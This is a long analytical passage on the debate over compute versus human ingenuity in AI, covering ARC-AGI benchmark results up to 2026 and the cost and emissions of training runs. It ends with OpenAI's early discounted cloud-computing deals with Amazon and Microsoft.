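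Brooks's argument about data was stronger. A network trained for self-driving cars had mistaken a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks wrote that no person would do this, because people know that stop signs are red. People see an object as the same colour in different light, and tens of millions of training images had not taught the network to do so. If more labelled images were collected, he argued, people would be encoding the missing knowledge in the labels. BERT and GPT-2, both already public when Brooks wrote, weaken the point about labels because they learned from ordinary text, although people wrote that text too.

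Brooks also observed that most machine learning problems required a person to design a network specifically for them. This is far less true now that the transformer handles language, images and much else. People have moved from designing a separate network for each problem to designing a few general ones, as Sutton favored.

Brooks believed that Moore's law was ending, which would undermine Sutton's first premise. He reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip going from one year to twenty. That had not happened for accelerators. Nvidia's V100, on sale from 2017, performs about 80 times as many operations per second as the 2010 GPU model that trained AlexNet, or roughly one doubling a year. Much of the gain came from human design, as Brooks expected, through lower-precision arithmetic and circuits specialised for multiplying matrices. He also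 feared that each new problem would need its own specialised chips, but the same accelerators have served most neural networks because nearly all of them consist mainly of matrix multiplication.

Brooks's other complaints were about waste. Training was becoming too expensive for universities, and its carbon footprint was growing. The computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, while a brain needs 20. A person may need only a handful of examples to learn what a network learns from billions. That gap has not closed. The blog post *Headroom for AI development* estimates that people are about four orders of magnitude more data-efficient than language models, citing a small model trained on 10 trillion tokens that was still generally weaker than GPT-4.

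His proposed lesson was to count "the total cost of any solution", human ingenuity included. This is a sensible rule, but it doesn't always favour his side, because a general method may take years of human work and still take little work per problem if it then solves hundreds of them. Floris den Hengst (2019) made a related case for specialised work, arguing that practical applications had brought the field its datasets and funding. Researchers who had waited for general methods to mature might have had no data to train them on.

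### Welling and scarce data

Welling's essay, *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?*, turned the discussion from compute to data. Jack Clark (2019), then at OpenAI, quoted it in the newsletter Import AI. Welling wrote that nobody could say whether AI needs human-designed models "without talking about the availability of data".

The reasoning rests on a familiar trade-off in statistics. A model with few built-in assumptions can fit almost any pattern, including accidental ones, and needs many examples to rule those out. Assumptions that are roughly right let the model learn from less data, but even small errors in them limit how good it can become, however much data is added later. This would explain Sutton's observation that built-in knowledge helps at first and then holds progress back, and it predicts that the change will come when there is enough data to replace the assumptions.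 As Welling's argument implies, the vision transformer did worse than convolutional networks when trained on a million images but caught up when trained on 300 million.

Welling's position holds in general only if data stay scarce for some important problems. Robotics looked like one such problem in 2019. OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand learned in a physics simulator, which is a human-designed model. In language, labelled examples were scarce for most tasks, but pre-training on plentiful unlabelled text made up for the shortage and greatly improved models such as T5, without anybody writing down a theory of grammar.

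Welling also wrote that AGI would need model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program predicts the consequences of its actions before it acts. MuZero's results partly supported this seven months later. Planning with a model helped the program a great deal, but it had learned the model rather than being given it.

Clark worried that researchers who run very large experiments and those who cannot might develop different assumptions about how much compute matters, and end up "speaking a different language".

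### Whether language models follow the lesson

Many people took the success of large language models as the strongest confirmation of Sutton's essay, but Sutton was not so sure. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that these models use massive computation and improve with it. But he said that they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, and that the supply of text on the internet limits them. He expected programs that learn from their own experience, by acting and seeing what happens, to overtake them eventually. Language models would then be another example of the bitter lesson, in which an approach that relies on human knowledge loses out.

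Sutton's objection is close to the complaint about labels that Brooks had made against him. It also fits poorly with Sutton's 2019 essay, which counted speech recognition as a success for general methods even though it learned from recordings of people, many of which people had transcribed. Language models are a fair example of the essay's lesson unless human data count as built-in knowledge, in which case Sutton's only clear examples are games that programs learned through self-play.

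Newer systems make it even harder to separate the contribution of computation from that of human knowledge. AlphaStar imitated human players before it learned by trial and error, and the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in 2024 learned from human writing before they did the same. A system that became as broadly capable without starting from human writing would settle the debate in Sutton's favour.

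### Chollet on buying skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that even if compute and data produce a program that beats the world champions at Dota 2, the victory alone cannot show progress toward general intelligence. Developers can give a system any level of skill by supplying unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, so its score does not show how well it copes with anything new.

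People can overestimate a machine's intelligence because they judge machines as they judge one another. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it using a general ability that would also help with many other tasks. A chess program may have no such ability. Researchers used their own intelligence to write it, and Chollet argued that observers confuse that process with the program it produced.

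He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights for different tasks and levels of skill, his measure is the average, over a range of tasks, of

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task departs from what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. A system that masters an unfamiliar task after three examples scores far higher than one that needs three million.

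This formula does not include computation, and Chollet discussed computational efficiency separately. His objection is therefore to gaining skill through large amounts of experience. It applies fully to OpenAI Five, which took tens of thousands of years of simulated play to master a game with 17 heroes. It would not apply to a program that spent a week processing three examples, however many chips it used.

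The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) praises the definition but expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced entirely to efficient learning.

### The first ARC test, 2019 to 2024

Chollet's paper introduced a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the rules draw only on ideas close to those people are born with or acquire very early, such as objects and counting. If Chollet was right, larger models would improve at other tasks while making little progress on this test.

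Large language models improved little on ARC-AGI in four years. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much more capable model, scored 5 per cent in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, published by ARC Prize. Chollet co-founded ARC Prize in 2024 as a contest, and it is now a foundation. During the first contest, the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent. Entrants to a parallel leaderboard could use the largest commercial models and a thousand times the compute, but ARC Prize (2024) was surprised to find that they made about the same progress. Test-time training, in which a program briefly retrains its network on each new puzzle's examples before answering, helped most in the main contest.

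Scores then jumped with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer and so can use more compute on harder questions. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored only 18 per cent in ARC Prize's testing and took 4.2 minutes per puzzle, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored 14 per cent and took 0.3 minutes. But in December 2024 o1-preview's successor, o3, scored 75.7 per cent within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute.

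The extra compute raised the score by 11.8 points over more than seven doublings, or about 1.6 points per doubling. The new kind of model had raised it far more. Compute was still important, because the new method worked by using more of it on each puzzle, and the amount used in training cannot be inferred from o3's scores. OpenAI had also trained this version on ARC's public puzzles.

Better methods then brought the price down. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) contrasts an earlier system that cost about $400 per puzzle with a later one that builds up a library of reusable concepts and reached 77.1 per cent for $2.56 per puzzle. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer GPU. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found systems with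 similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold.

### ARC-AGI-2 on limited hardware

ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the year's winning program scored 24 per cent at $0.20 per puzzle. In its review of the year, ARC Prize (2025) still thought AGI would take new ideas.

In 2026, Nicky Case and Nora Danger went against the trend in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* with a program that contains no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain a puzzle, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. This built-in knowledge helped, as Sutton said it does at first. The program solved 13.3 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each, and combined with the 2025 winner, it scored 31.5 per cent on the contest's leaderboard.

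It did not stay competitive for long. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25 per cent on the hidden puzzles and that three other teams had passed 85 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The contest runs every entry offline on modest hardware, so nobody could win by renting a data centre.

Simon Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes an entry that scored 87.2 per cent on the public leaderboard using four small GPUs for twelve hours. Several copies of a language model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another copy checks and revises their answers. To fit the model onto the GPUs, Frieder removed parts of it and stored the rest as three-bit numbers. He credits the result to the combination of many such choices.

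These are all algorithmic innovations, but the model was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and the contest's hardware limits don't count the compute others used to train it. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, is clearer evidence for the importance of ideas. Faisal reports that it scored 35.7 per cent, which is well above the previous year's winning score, though on a different set of puzzles, and far below the 2026 winner's.

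### ARC-AGI-3 and the two test setups

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The program sees a grid and a list of permitted actions, but not the rules or the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who are new to the game, so the test measures experience directly, as Chollet's definition requires. The best model scored 0.51 per cent at launch. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent.

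Part of the difficulty lay in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the company kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The model also produced a sixth as much output. Chollet told The Decoder that such settings were fair if they were available to all customers and "not developed for ARC-AGI-3".

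In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Schema, a harness that has the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. With no change to its parameters, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 per cent on the public games. Public games are easier to prepare for than hidden ones, and the researchers gave the model a second attempt at games where it had scored below 80. Even so, training compute cannot explain the difference between 13 and 95 per cent, because the model was the same.

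ARC Prize now reports two scores on its hidden games. One uses the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other uses an adapted harness with the company's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising long records. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, and the rest from Faisal:

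| Model | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | not reported |

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, was the first model to reach 100 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's best run in the adapted setup cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its best standard run, so the adapted setup does not raise scores by using more computation. GPT-6 Astra also scored at least 96.7 per cent in the adapted setup at every level of reasoning effort, including none.

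But under the standard setup, where the harness stayed the same, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent between July and September. That gain came from a better model, but we can't tell from the scores how much of it was due to training compute and how much to new training methods.

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96 per cent of game levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after programs could finish the games. By the test's measure, a model trained at very large scale now learns unfamiliar games from less experience than people do.

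Chollet's argument still holds in a weaker form. The action count measures experience inside the game, but his formula also includes the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and nobody has measured how much of that a model gets from its training. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that such tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It plans a fourth test, on inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

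While playing, Astra wrote itself compact notes in a kind of algebra, recording where objects were and how they interacted. Gary Marcus, who has campaigned for years for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Sutton could also claim vindication, because ARC Prize reports that Astra devised the notation as it played. He had written that researchers should build systems that can make discoveries rather than ones that contain the researchers' own discoveries.

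### The question that remained

Few of the participants' positions conflict once each side grants that AI needs both computing power and human ideas. Sutton's general methods are human inventions, and Brooks never proposed doing without computers. Schema is purely a change of method, but it works only with a model that can write good programs, and training such a model takes a great deal of compute. GPT-4o would have gained little from the extra compute that o3 used, because it had no comparable way of using more compute.

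If compute and ideas multiply each other's effects, it makes little sense to credit a system to one or the other. A laboratory with a limited budget needs to know how much progress its next million dollars would bring if spent on chips, and how much if spent on researchers. The answer can change from year to year, and depends partly on whether researchers can find better methods in small experiments or must first pay for a large run, as with OpenAI Five and Rerun.

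## What large training runs cost in 2019, and what was forecast

The training run for the largest T5 model would have cost about half a million dollars at Google's 2019 list prices, a tiny fraction of the billions that OpenAI said it needed. That figure excludes experiments, failures and salaries, and OpenAI expected later runs to be far larger. Researchers disagreed about how long anyone could afford such growth.

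### From operations to dollars

A laboratory that rents its chips pays by the hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, write the cost of a run as

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip sustains in practice, and dividing by 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

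Nvidia's V100, the standard accelerator of 2019 outside Google, has a peak speed of 125 × 10^12 operations per second in low-precision arithmetic. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, give its cloud price as $2.48 an hour, or $0.74 for customers who let the provider interrupt their work. With OpenAI's usual assumption of 33 per cent utilisation, one petaflop/s-day takes

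8.64 × 10^19 / (125 × 10^12 × 0.33 × 3,600) ≈ 582 hours

and costs about $1,440, or $430 at the interruptible price.

Utilisation is the least certain number here. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that when OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in 2020, each chip sustained only 24.6 × 10^12 operations per second, 20 per cent of its peak. At that speed a petaflop/s-day takes one chip 976 hours and costs $2,420.

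Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, also published figures for T5's largest version. Its training took 4.05 × 10^22 operations, or 469 petaflop/s-days, on 512 third-generation TPUs over 20 days. Each chip had a peak speed of 123 × 10^12 and ran at 37 per cent of it. Google's price was $8 an hour for a board of four chips, or $2 per chip:

4.05 × 10^22 / (123 × 10^12 × 0.37 × 3,600) ≈ 247,000 chip-hours

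247,000 × $2 = $494,000

On V100s running at the speed OpenAI measured for GPT-3, the same operations would have cost $1.13 million.

Some well-known 2019 estimates of training costs appear to charge the price of a four-chip TPU board for each chip. *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of up to $250,000 for XLNet, which was trained on 512 chips for two and a half days. Charging the board price of $8 an hour for every chip gives almost exactly that figure, while $2 an hour per chip gives about $61,000. Strubell and colleagues' estimate of $2,074 to $6,912 for training BERT on 16 TPU chips is probably four times too high for the same reason.

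### Renting, buying and wearing out

A company that owns its chips pays for the hardware at the start instead of renting it, and can keep using it after a training run ends. To find what one run costs such a company, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much value the hardware loses during training, which is called the amortised cost. The paper assumes that hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value each year, because newer chips do more for the same money.

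Google doesn't sell TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues estimated what they cost from Nvidia's prices and manufacturing costs. Their figures imply about $10,600 for each third-generation chip with its share of the servers and network. If T5's chips were a year old when training began, the different costs of the run are roughly:

| What the figure measures | Cost |
|---|---|
| Renting the chips at Google's list price | $494,000 |
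| Buying 512 chips, with servers and network | $5.4 million |
| Value the hardware lost in 20 days | $70,000 |
| Electricity, at $0.12 per kilowatt-hour | $10,000 |

The $5.4 million purchase price is almost 70 times the amortised cost of using the hardware for this one run. Because someone has to raise that money first, the purchase price is the better guide to who can enter the field. The amortised cost better reflects what an established company gives up by training one more model. It is low partly because it leaves out buildings, staff and idle chip time. Across the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, cloud prices were about twice the amortised cost, compared with six times here.

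The same distinction explains why people quote such different costs for one model. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had an amortised cost of $40 million, including energy, and that its hardware cost $800 million to buy. In 2018 OpenAI believed that the hardware used for the largest training runs had cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy.

### The experiments behind a final run

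Strubell and colleagues had logs of all the training runs for their prize-winning 2018 program for analysing sentences. Training the final model once took 120 GPU-hours and would have cost $52 to $175 in the cloud. But over 172 days they had launched 4,789 training jobs, some of which crashed within minutes. Together these used 27 years of GPU time, which would have cost $103,000 to $350,000 to rent, about 2,000 times as much as training the final model once. They calculated that buying enough GPUs for the project would have cost $145,000 plus electricity, around half the full rental price, and proposed that governments fund shared computing centres for universities.

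Nobody repeats a run as large as T5's thousands of times. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a large language model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation in total as the final training run alone. They also found that pay for researchers and engineers, including equity, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the development cost of four large models.

Later accounts suggest that final runs make up a smaller part of a laboratory's spending than those multiples imply. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs accounted for about 23 per cent of it at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. These figures are compatible with the multiples because a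 company's research budget also pays for basic research and for models it never releases. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently, so they probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

### Emissions, and a mistaken estimate

Strubell and colleagues also estimated the carbon dioxide emissions from training language models. They trained several models for up to a day each, recorded the power the processors drew, and scaled the result up to the training times the developers had reported. They then multiplied by 1.58 to account for cooling and other overheads in an average data centre, and converted the energy to emissions using the average for American electricity.

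| Work | Hardware | Hours | Cloud price | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, larger version | 8 P100 GPUs | 84 | $289 to $981 | 87 kg |
| BERT, smaller version | 64 V100 GPUs | 79 | $3,751 to $12,571 | 652 kg |
| Architecture search | 8 P100 GPUs | 274,120 | $0.9 to $3.2 million | 284 tonnes |

The last row is for a project in which Google trained thousands of candidate networks to find a better transformer. By Strubell and colleagues' figures, 284 tonnes is about what five cars emit in their lifetimes, including fuel. Newspapers and magazines then presented that figure as the emissions from training a single model.

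Patterson and colleagues showed two years later that the estimate was also far too high. Some of them had designed the search, so they knew how it had worked but also had an interest in the answer. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that every candidate was a full-sized transformer trained on batches of 32,768 tokens. The search had used a smaller transformer, which reduced the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and batches of 4,096 tokens, which reduced it by another factor of eight. In an average American data centre, the search would have emitted about 15 tonnes, nearly 19 times less than the published figure. At the P100 price that Strubell and colleagues used, the upper estimate of $3.2 million falls to about $172,000.

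Google had actually emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the 2019 estimate, partly because its TPUs and data centre used less electricity than average equipment. Strubell and colleagues had set out to describe average equipment, so that part of the difference was not their mistake. Patterson and colleagues also conceded that the search paper had scattered the necessary details over several sections. For the ordinary transformer, the 2019 estimate was too low. Strubell and colleagues had estimated 201 kilowatt-hours for the run in the first row of the table, but the power Patterson and colleagues measured implies 316.

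The search seems to have prevented more emissions than it caused. Google used the resulting network, the Evolved Transformer, for a chatbot called Meena, and Patterson and colleagues calculate that this saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions in Meena's training alone, 15 times what the search had emitted. An algorithmic innovation that takes a lot of compute to find can save more compute later if people reuse it.

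The 2019 estimate of the search's emissions was wrong, but training GPT-3 in 2020 emitted about 552 tonnes, almost twice that estimate.

### Efficiency beside accuracy

In July 2019 Schwartz and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, complained that researchers were in effect "buying" better results. They called such work Red AI, and described the cost of a result as proportional to

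E × D × H

where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the number of examples and H is the number of training runs needed to choose the settings. Doubling any of them doubles the cost, while accuracy tends to rise by a fixed amount each time the model or the data grows by a constant factor. In Strubell and colleagues' project, H was in the thousands.

Schwartz and colleagues read 60 papers from leading conferences to find out what researchers were aiming for. Of the sampled papers from ACL, the main conference on language, 90 per cent claimed better accuracy as their main contribution and 10 per cent argued for better efficiency. At CVPR, the vision conference, the shares were 75 and 20 per cent.

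They proposed that researchers report efficiency beside accuracy, and that the field judge papers by both. They preferred to measure efficiency by the total number of floating-point operations, including those spent on choosing settings. This count is the same in any laboratory, so it makes methods comparable. Emissions, by contrast, depend on the local power grid, electricity use on the chip, and running time on whatever else the machine is doing. The number of parameters doesn't show how much work a network does with each one. Counting operations has limits too, since it ignores memory and the count varies with how well the program is written. It is also an imperfect guide to cost, because T5's operations would have cost more than twice as much on V100s as on TPUs.

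Schwartz and colleagues considered large experiments valuable but too dominant, and wanted "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" to be able to write a first-rate paper. ELECTRA, which reported accuracy and training compute together, is the kind of work they had in mind.

The idea gained support among researchers. Patterson and colleagues endorsed it, two language conferences in 2021 invited papers on efficient methods, and a 2025 literature review, also titled *Green AI*, finds that the original definition remains widely cited. The companies that train the largest models have mostly not adopted the idea. Our World in Data reported on 2 December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database lack a figure for training compute, and that many of these are the newest leading models.

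### OpenAI and the world's hardware budget

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, enough to pay for about 2,000 training runs the size of T5's at about $500,000 each. But OpenAI was planning for larger runs. If the cost of the largest run rose tenfold every year, it would go from $500,000 to $500 million in three years.

In 2018 OpenAI gave two economic reasons why growth might continue. Companies used most of their neural-network hardware to run models rather than train them, so they could switch chips to training or afford to buy many more. The world also spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away".

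The trillion-dollar figure leaves less room for growth than it seems to. Going from hardware worth about $5 million to $1 trillion takes just over five tenfold increases. Even with cheaper chips, a laboratory that kept to OpenAI's trend would have reached $1 trillion in six or seven years, and it could never have bought all the world's hardware for one model. The point about inference was stronger, because customers who pay to use a model also pay for chips.

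OpenAI's post said only that it would be a mistake to be confident that growth would stop in the short term. Brockman went further that summer, telling Congress he expected the trend to last another five years on proven hardware. The trend did not last that long. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run of mid-2023 would have taken about two billion petaflop/s-days. The highest estimate for any model so far, according to Our World in Data, is 9.4 × 10^26 operations, or about 11 million petaflop/s-days, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026. The old trend would have reached that level in the spring of 2021.

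### Carey's ceilings

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a July guest post for AI Impacts, Ryan Carey (2018) calculated when the growth of training runs would become unaffordable. The calculation started from AlphaGo Zero, with an estimated cost of $10 million including experiments. That estimate was a compromise between the $35 million that the final run alone would have cost at public cloud prices and Google's own costs, which Carey thought were about a tenth of that.

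On the trend Carey used, compute grew tenfold about every year. The price of a given amount of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, and then set two ceilings:

- A technology company might spend $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. Growth would reach that level in 3.7 to 4.6 years.
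- The American government might spend $200 billion, or one per cent of national income, as it did on the Manhattan Project at its peak. That would take about five to six years.

Specialised chips that made computation a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, so the trend could last ten at the very most. (There is a small slip in the calculation. Carey uses 0.97, the number of years per tenfold increase, as if it were the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting it brings each date forward by a few months.)

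Carey was right about prices and that the trend had to end. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023, or about tenfold every six years. But the trend broke long before anyone came near either ceiling. GPT-4's amortised cost in 2023 was one five-hundredth of Carey's $20 billion ceiling for a company. The ceilings were upper bounds, as Carey said, and did not help predict when growth would slow.

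In the post, Carey also considered what such runs might achieve. Carey estimated that simulating a human brain for 18 years would take around 7 million petaflop/s-days, using a middle estimate of how much detail the simulation needs, and expected the trend to pass that mark within three and a half years. The estimated compute for GPT-6 Astra, eight years later, is above that mark. Carey thought the mark was meaningful only if the program learned as efficiently as a brain does. AlphaGo Zero had needed 2.5 million games to become superhuman, or about 300 years of play at an hour a game. Carey therefore set a second mark, a brain simulation running for 300 years, which the trend would pass about 14 months after the first, and thought that general intelligence might arrive either before or after it. Passing the first mark also proves little, because estimates of the compute needed to simulate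 a brain differ by a factor of more than 10^11.

### Pesenti's wall

In July 2019, Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, said that Facebook and Google were reaching the most compute they could afford for one experiment (quoted from VentureBeat in Slashdot's *AI Has a Compute Dependency Problem, Facebook VP Says*). He still saw gains from more compute, but thought progress might come to depend on better software and hardware.

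In December, Pesenti told Wired that the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold each year (Knight, 2019). He said an experiment might now cost seven figures, but it would not reach nine or ten, because "nobody can afford that". He added that in many ways the field had already hit the wall.

Pesenti's starting point was about right. Google was then training Meena on 1,024 TPUs for 30 days, which comes to nearly $1.5 million at $2 per chip-hour. He was also right that costs could not go on rising tenfold a year. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the largest runs had risen only 2.4-fold a year since 2016, so by that measure costs were already growing much more slowly than he believed.

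He was wrong about what companies could afford. By 2023, the hardware for GPT-4 had already cost nine figures to buy. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, puts the amortised cost of the most expensive run now in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times GPT-4's.

The cost of a training run may also have reached $1 billion. Denain and Wu's formula gives a rough cost for training GPT-6 Astra on rented chips. They assume a chip with a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 operations a second, utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 35 per cent utilisation and $1.50 an hour, Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 operations would take about 750 million chip-hours and cost $1.1 billion. Newer chips might halve that cost. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues predicted that the largest run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027, which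 now looks close to right.

Pesenti wrongly treated the amount companies could afford to spend on training as fixed. In 2019, a research manager had to justify an experiment by how it might benefit existing products. Once people paid for language models directly, a much larger training run could make commercial sense.

### Spending and computing power up to 2026

OpenAI's spending shows how far the limit moved. In May 2026 Brockman testified that the company's computing costs had risen from roughly $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*, 2026). That is a 1,700-fold increase, or an average of 2.3-fold a year. The $50 billion includes the cost of serving users, so it isn't comparable to the price of a training run or to Pesenti's limit for one experiment. In 2017 OpenAI had no product like ChatGPT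 to run, and almost all of its computing was for research.

For the industry as a whole, Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, more slowly than the fivefold growth in the training compute of leading language models. Cheaper computation accounts for the difference, since 3.5-fold growth in cost times 1.49-fold growth in computation per dollar is about 5.2. The 3.5-fold rate is higher than both Cottier and colleagues' 2.4-fold rate and the rate Poleg's chart suggests. These estimates cover different models and periods, and figures are most often missing for the newest models.

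Very large runs also became common. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 35 per cent utilisation, it could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training in about three weeks.

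That leaves room for larger runs, but they can't grow fivefold a year indefinitely. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest run grows fivefold a year while the supply of new chips grows at that slower rate, the run's share of the supply doubles each year, leaving a smaller share for other work.

Funding may also become tighter. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists a June 2026 finding that, by the end of the year, the largest cloud companies were on course to have capital spending that exceeded the cash they take in. But an August case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

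Training compute has also grown because runs have become longer, which none of the 2018 and 2019 forecasts emphasized. The training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of all growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. It expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months. Beyond that length, developers do better to start later with newer chips and methods.

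## How OpenAI, Microsoft and other labs acted on the claim

Before OpenAI asked investors for billions of dollars, it got much of its computing power cheaply from cloud companies that wanted to be associated with it. The first was Amazon, which sold OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million. These figures come from an August 2016 Microsoft slide deck, which the technology news site GeekWire found among more than 200 documents, many of them exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. GeekWire describes the exhibits as a partial record selected to support Musk's claims.

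### Discounted computing, 2016 to 2018

Microsoft wanted OpenAI as a customer for its cloud service, Azure. Hours after OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked colleagues whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part. In August 2016 Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Musk that he had negotiated a "$50 million compute donation" from Microsoft, spread over three years.

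PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes Microsoft emails about a deal in which OpenAI would pay $10 million for Azure services with a list price of $60 million. An hour on one GPU cost OpenAI $0.24, compared with a list price of $1.15. Microsoft expected to lose $15 million on the deal, much less than the $50 million discount. But OpenAI was on course to use up three years' worth of computing in a year and a half.

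The Dota 2 project needed still more computing power. In June 2017 Musk called Nadella to ask for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs. Nadella agreed to supply more computing at a discount, according to a trial document quoted by PC Gamer. After OpenAI's bot beat the world's best players one-on-one that August, Altman asked for help with the five-a-side game. He thought it would take about $300 million of computing at list prices, and OpenAI could pay for only some of that. Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, calculated that the deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million and called it a "non-starter". Altman then offered to share OpenAI's technology with Microsoft's Xbox games division. The Xbox team liked the idea but was unwilling to cover the extra $35 million to $50 million of Azure credits that OpenAI wanted.

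The argument inside Microsoft continued until January 2018. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) covers the email thread, which became public as trial evidence in May 2026. Nadella thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than any of Microsoft's own teams, but complained that Microsoft was only renting out hardware and learning nothing from it. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no sign of an imminent breakthrough. In Zander's worst case, OpenAI would leave for Amazon, criticise Azure as it left and then invent something important for a competitor.

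These executives mostly agreed that more computing power would make a better Dota bot, but they objected to paying for it when they would get no technology and little publicity in return. OpenAI took the project to Google.

Such a move was easier for OpenAI than for most customers, because it had written its own software, Rapid, for running experiments on rented machines. In Datadog's *Scaling AI Infrastructure at OpenAI* (2019), an OpenAI engineer describes how the Dota team changed cloud providers partway through the project and grew from 60,000 processor cores to 128,000, with little disruption for the researchers. OpenAI could therefore go wherever computing was cheapest, which made it an unattractive partner.

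### From donations to investors

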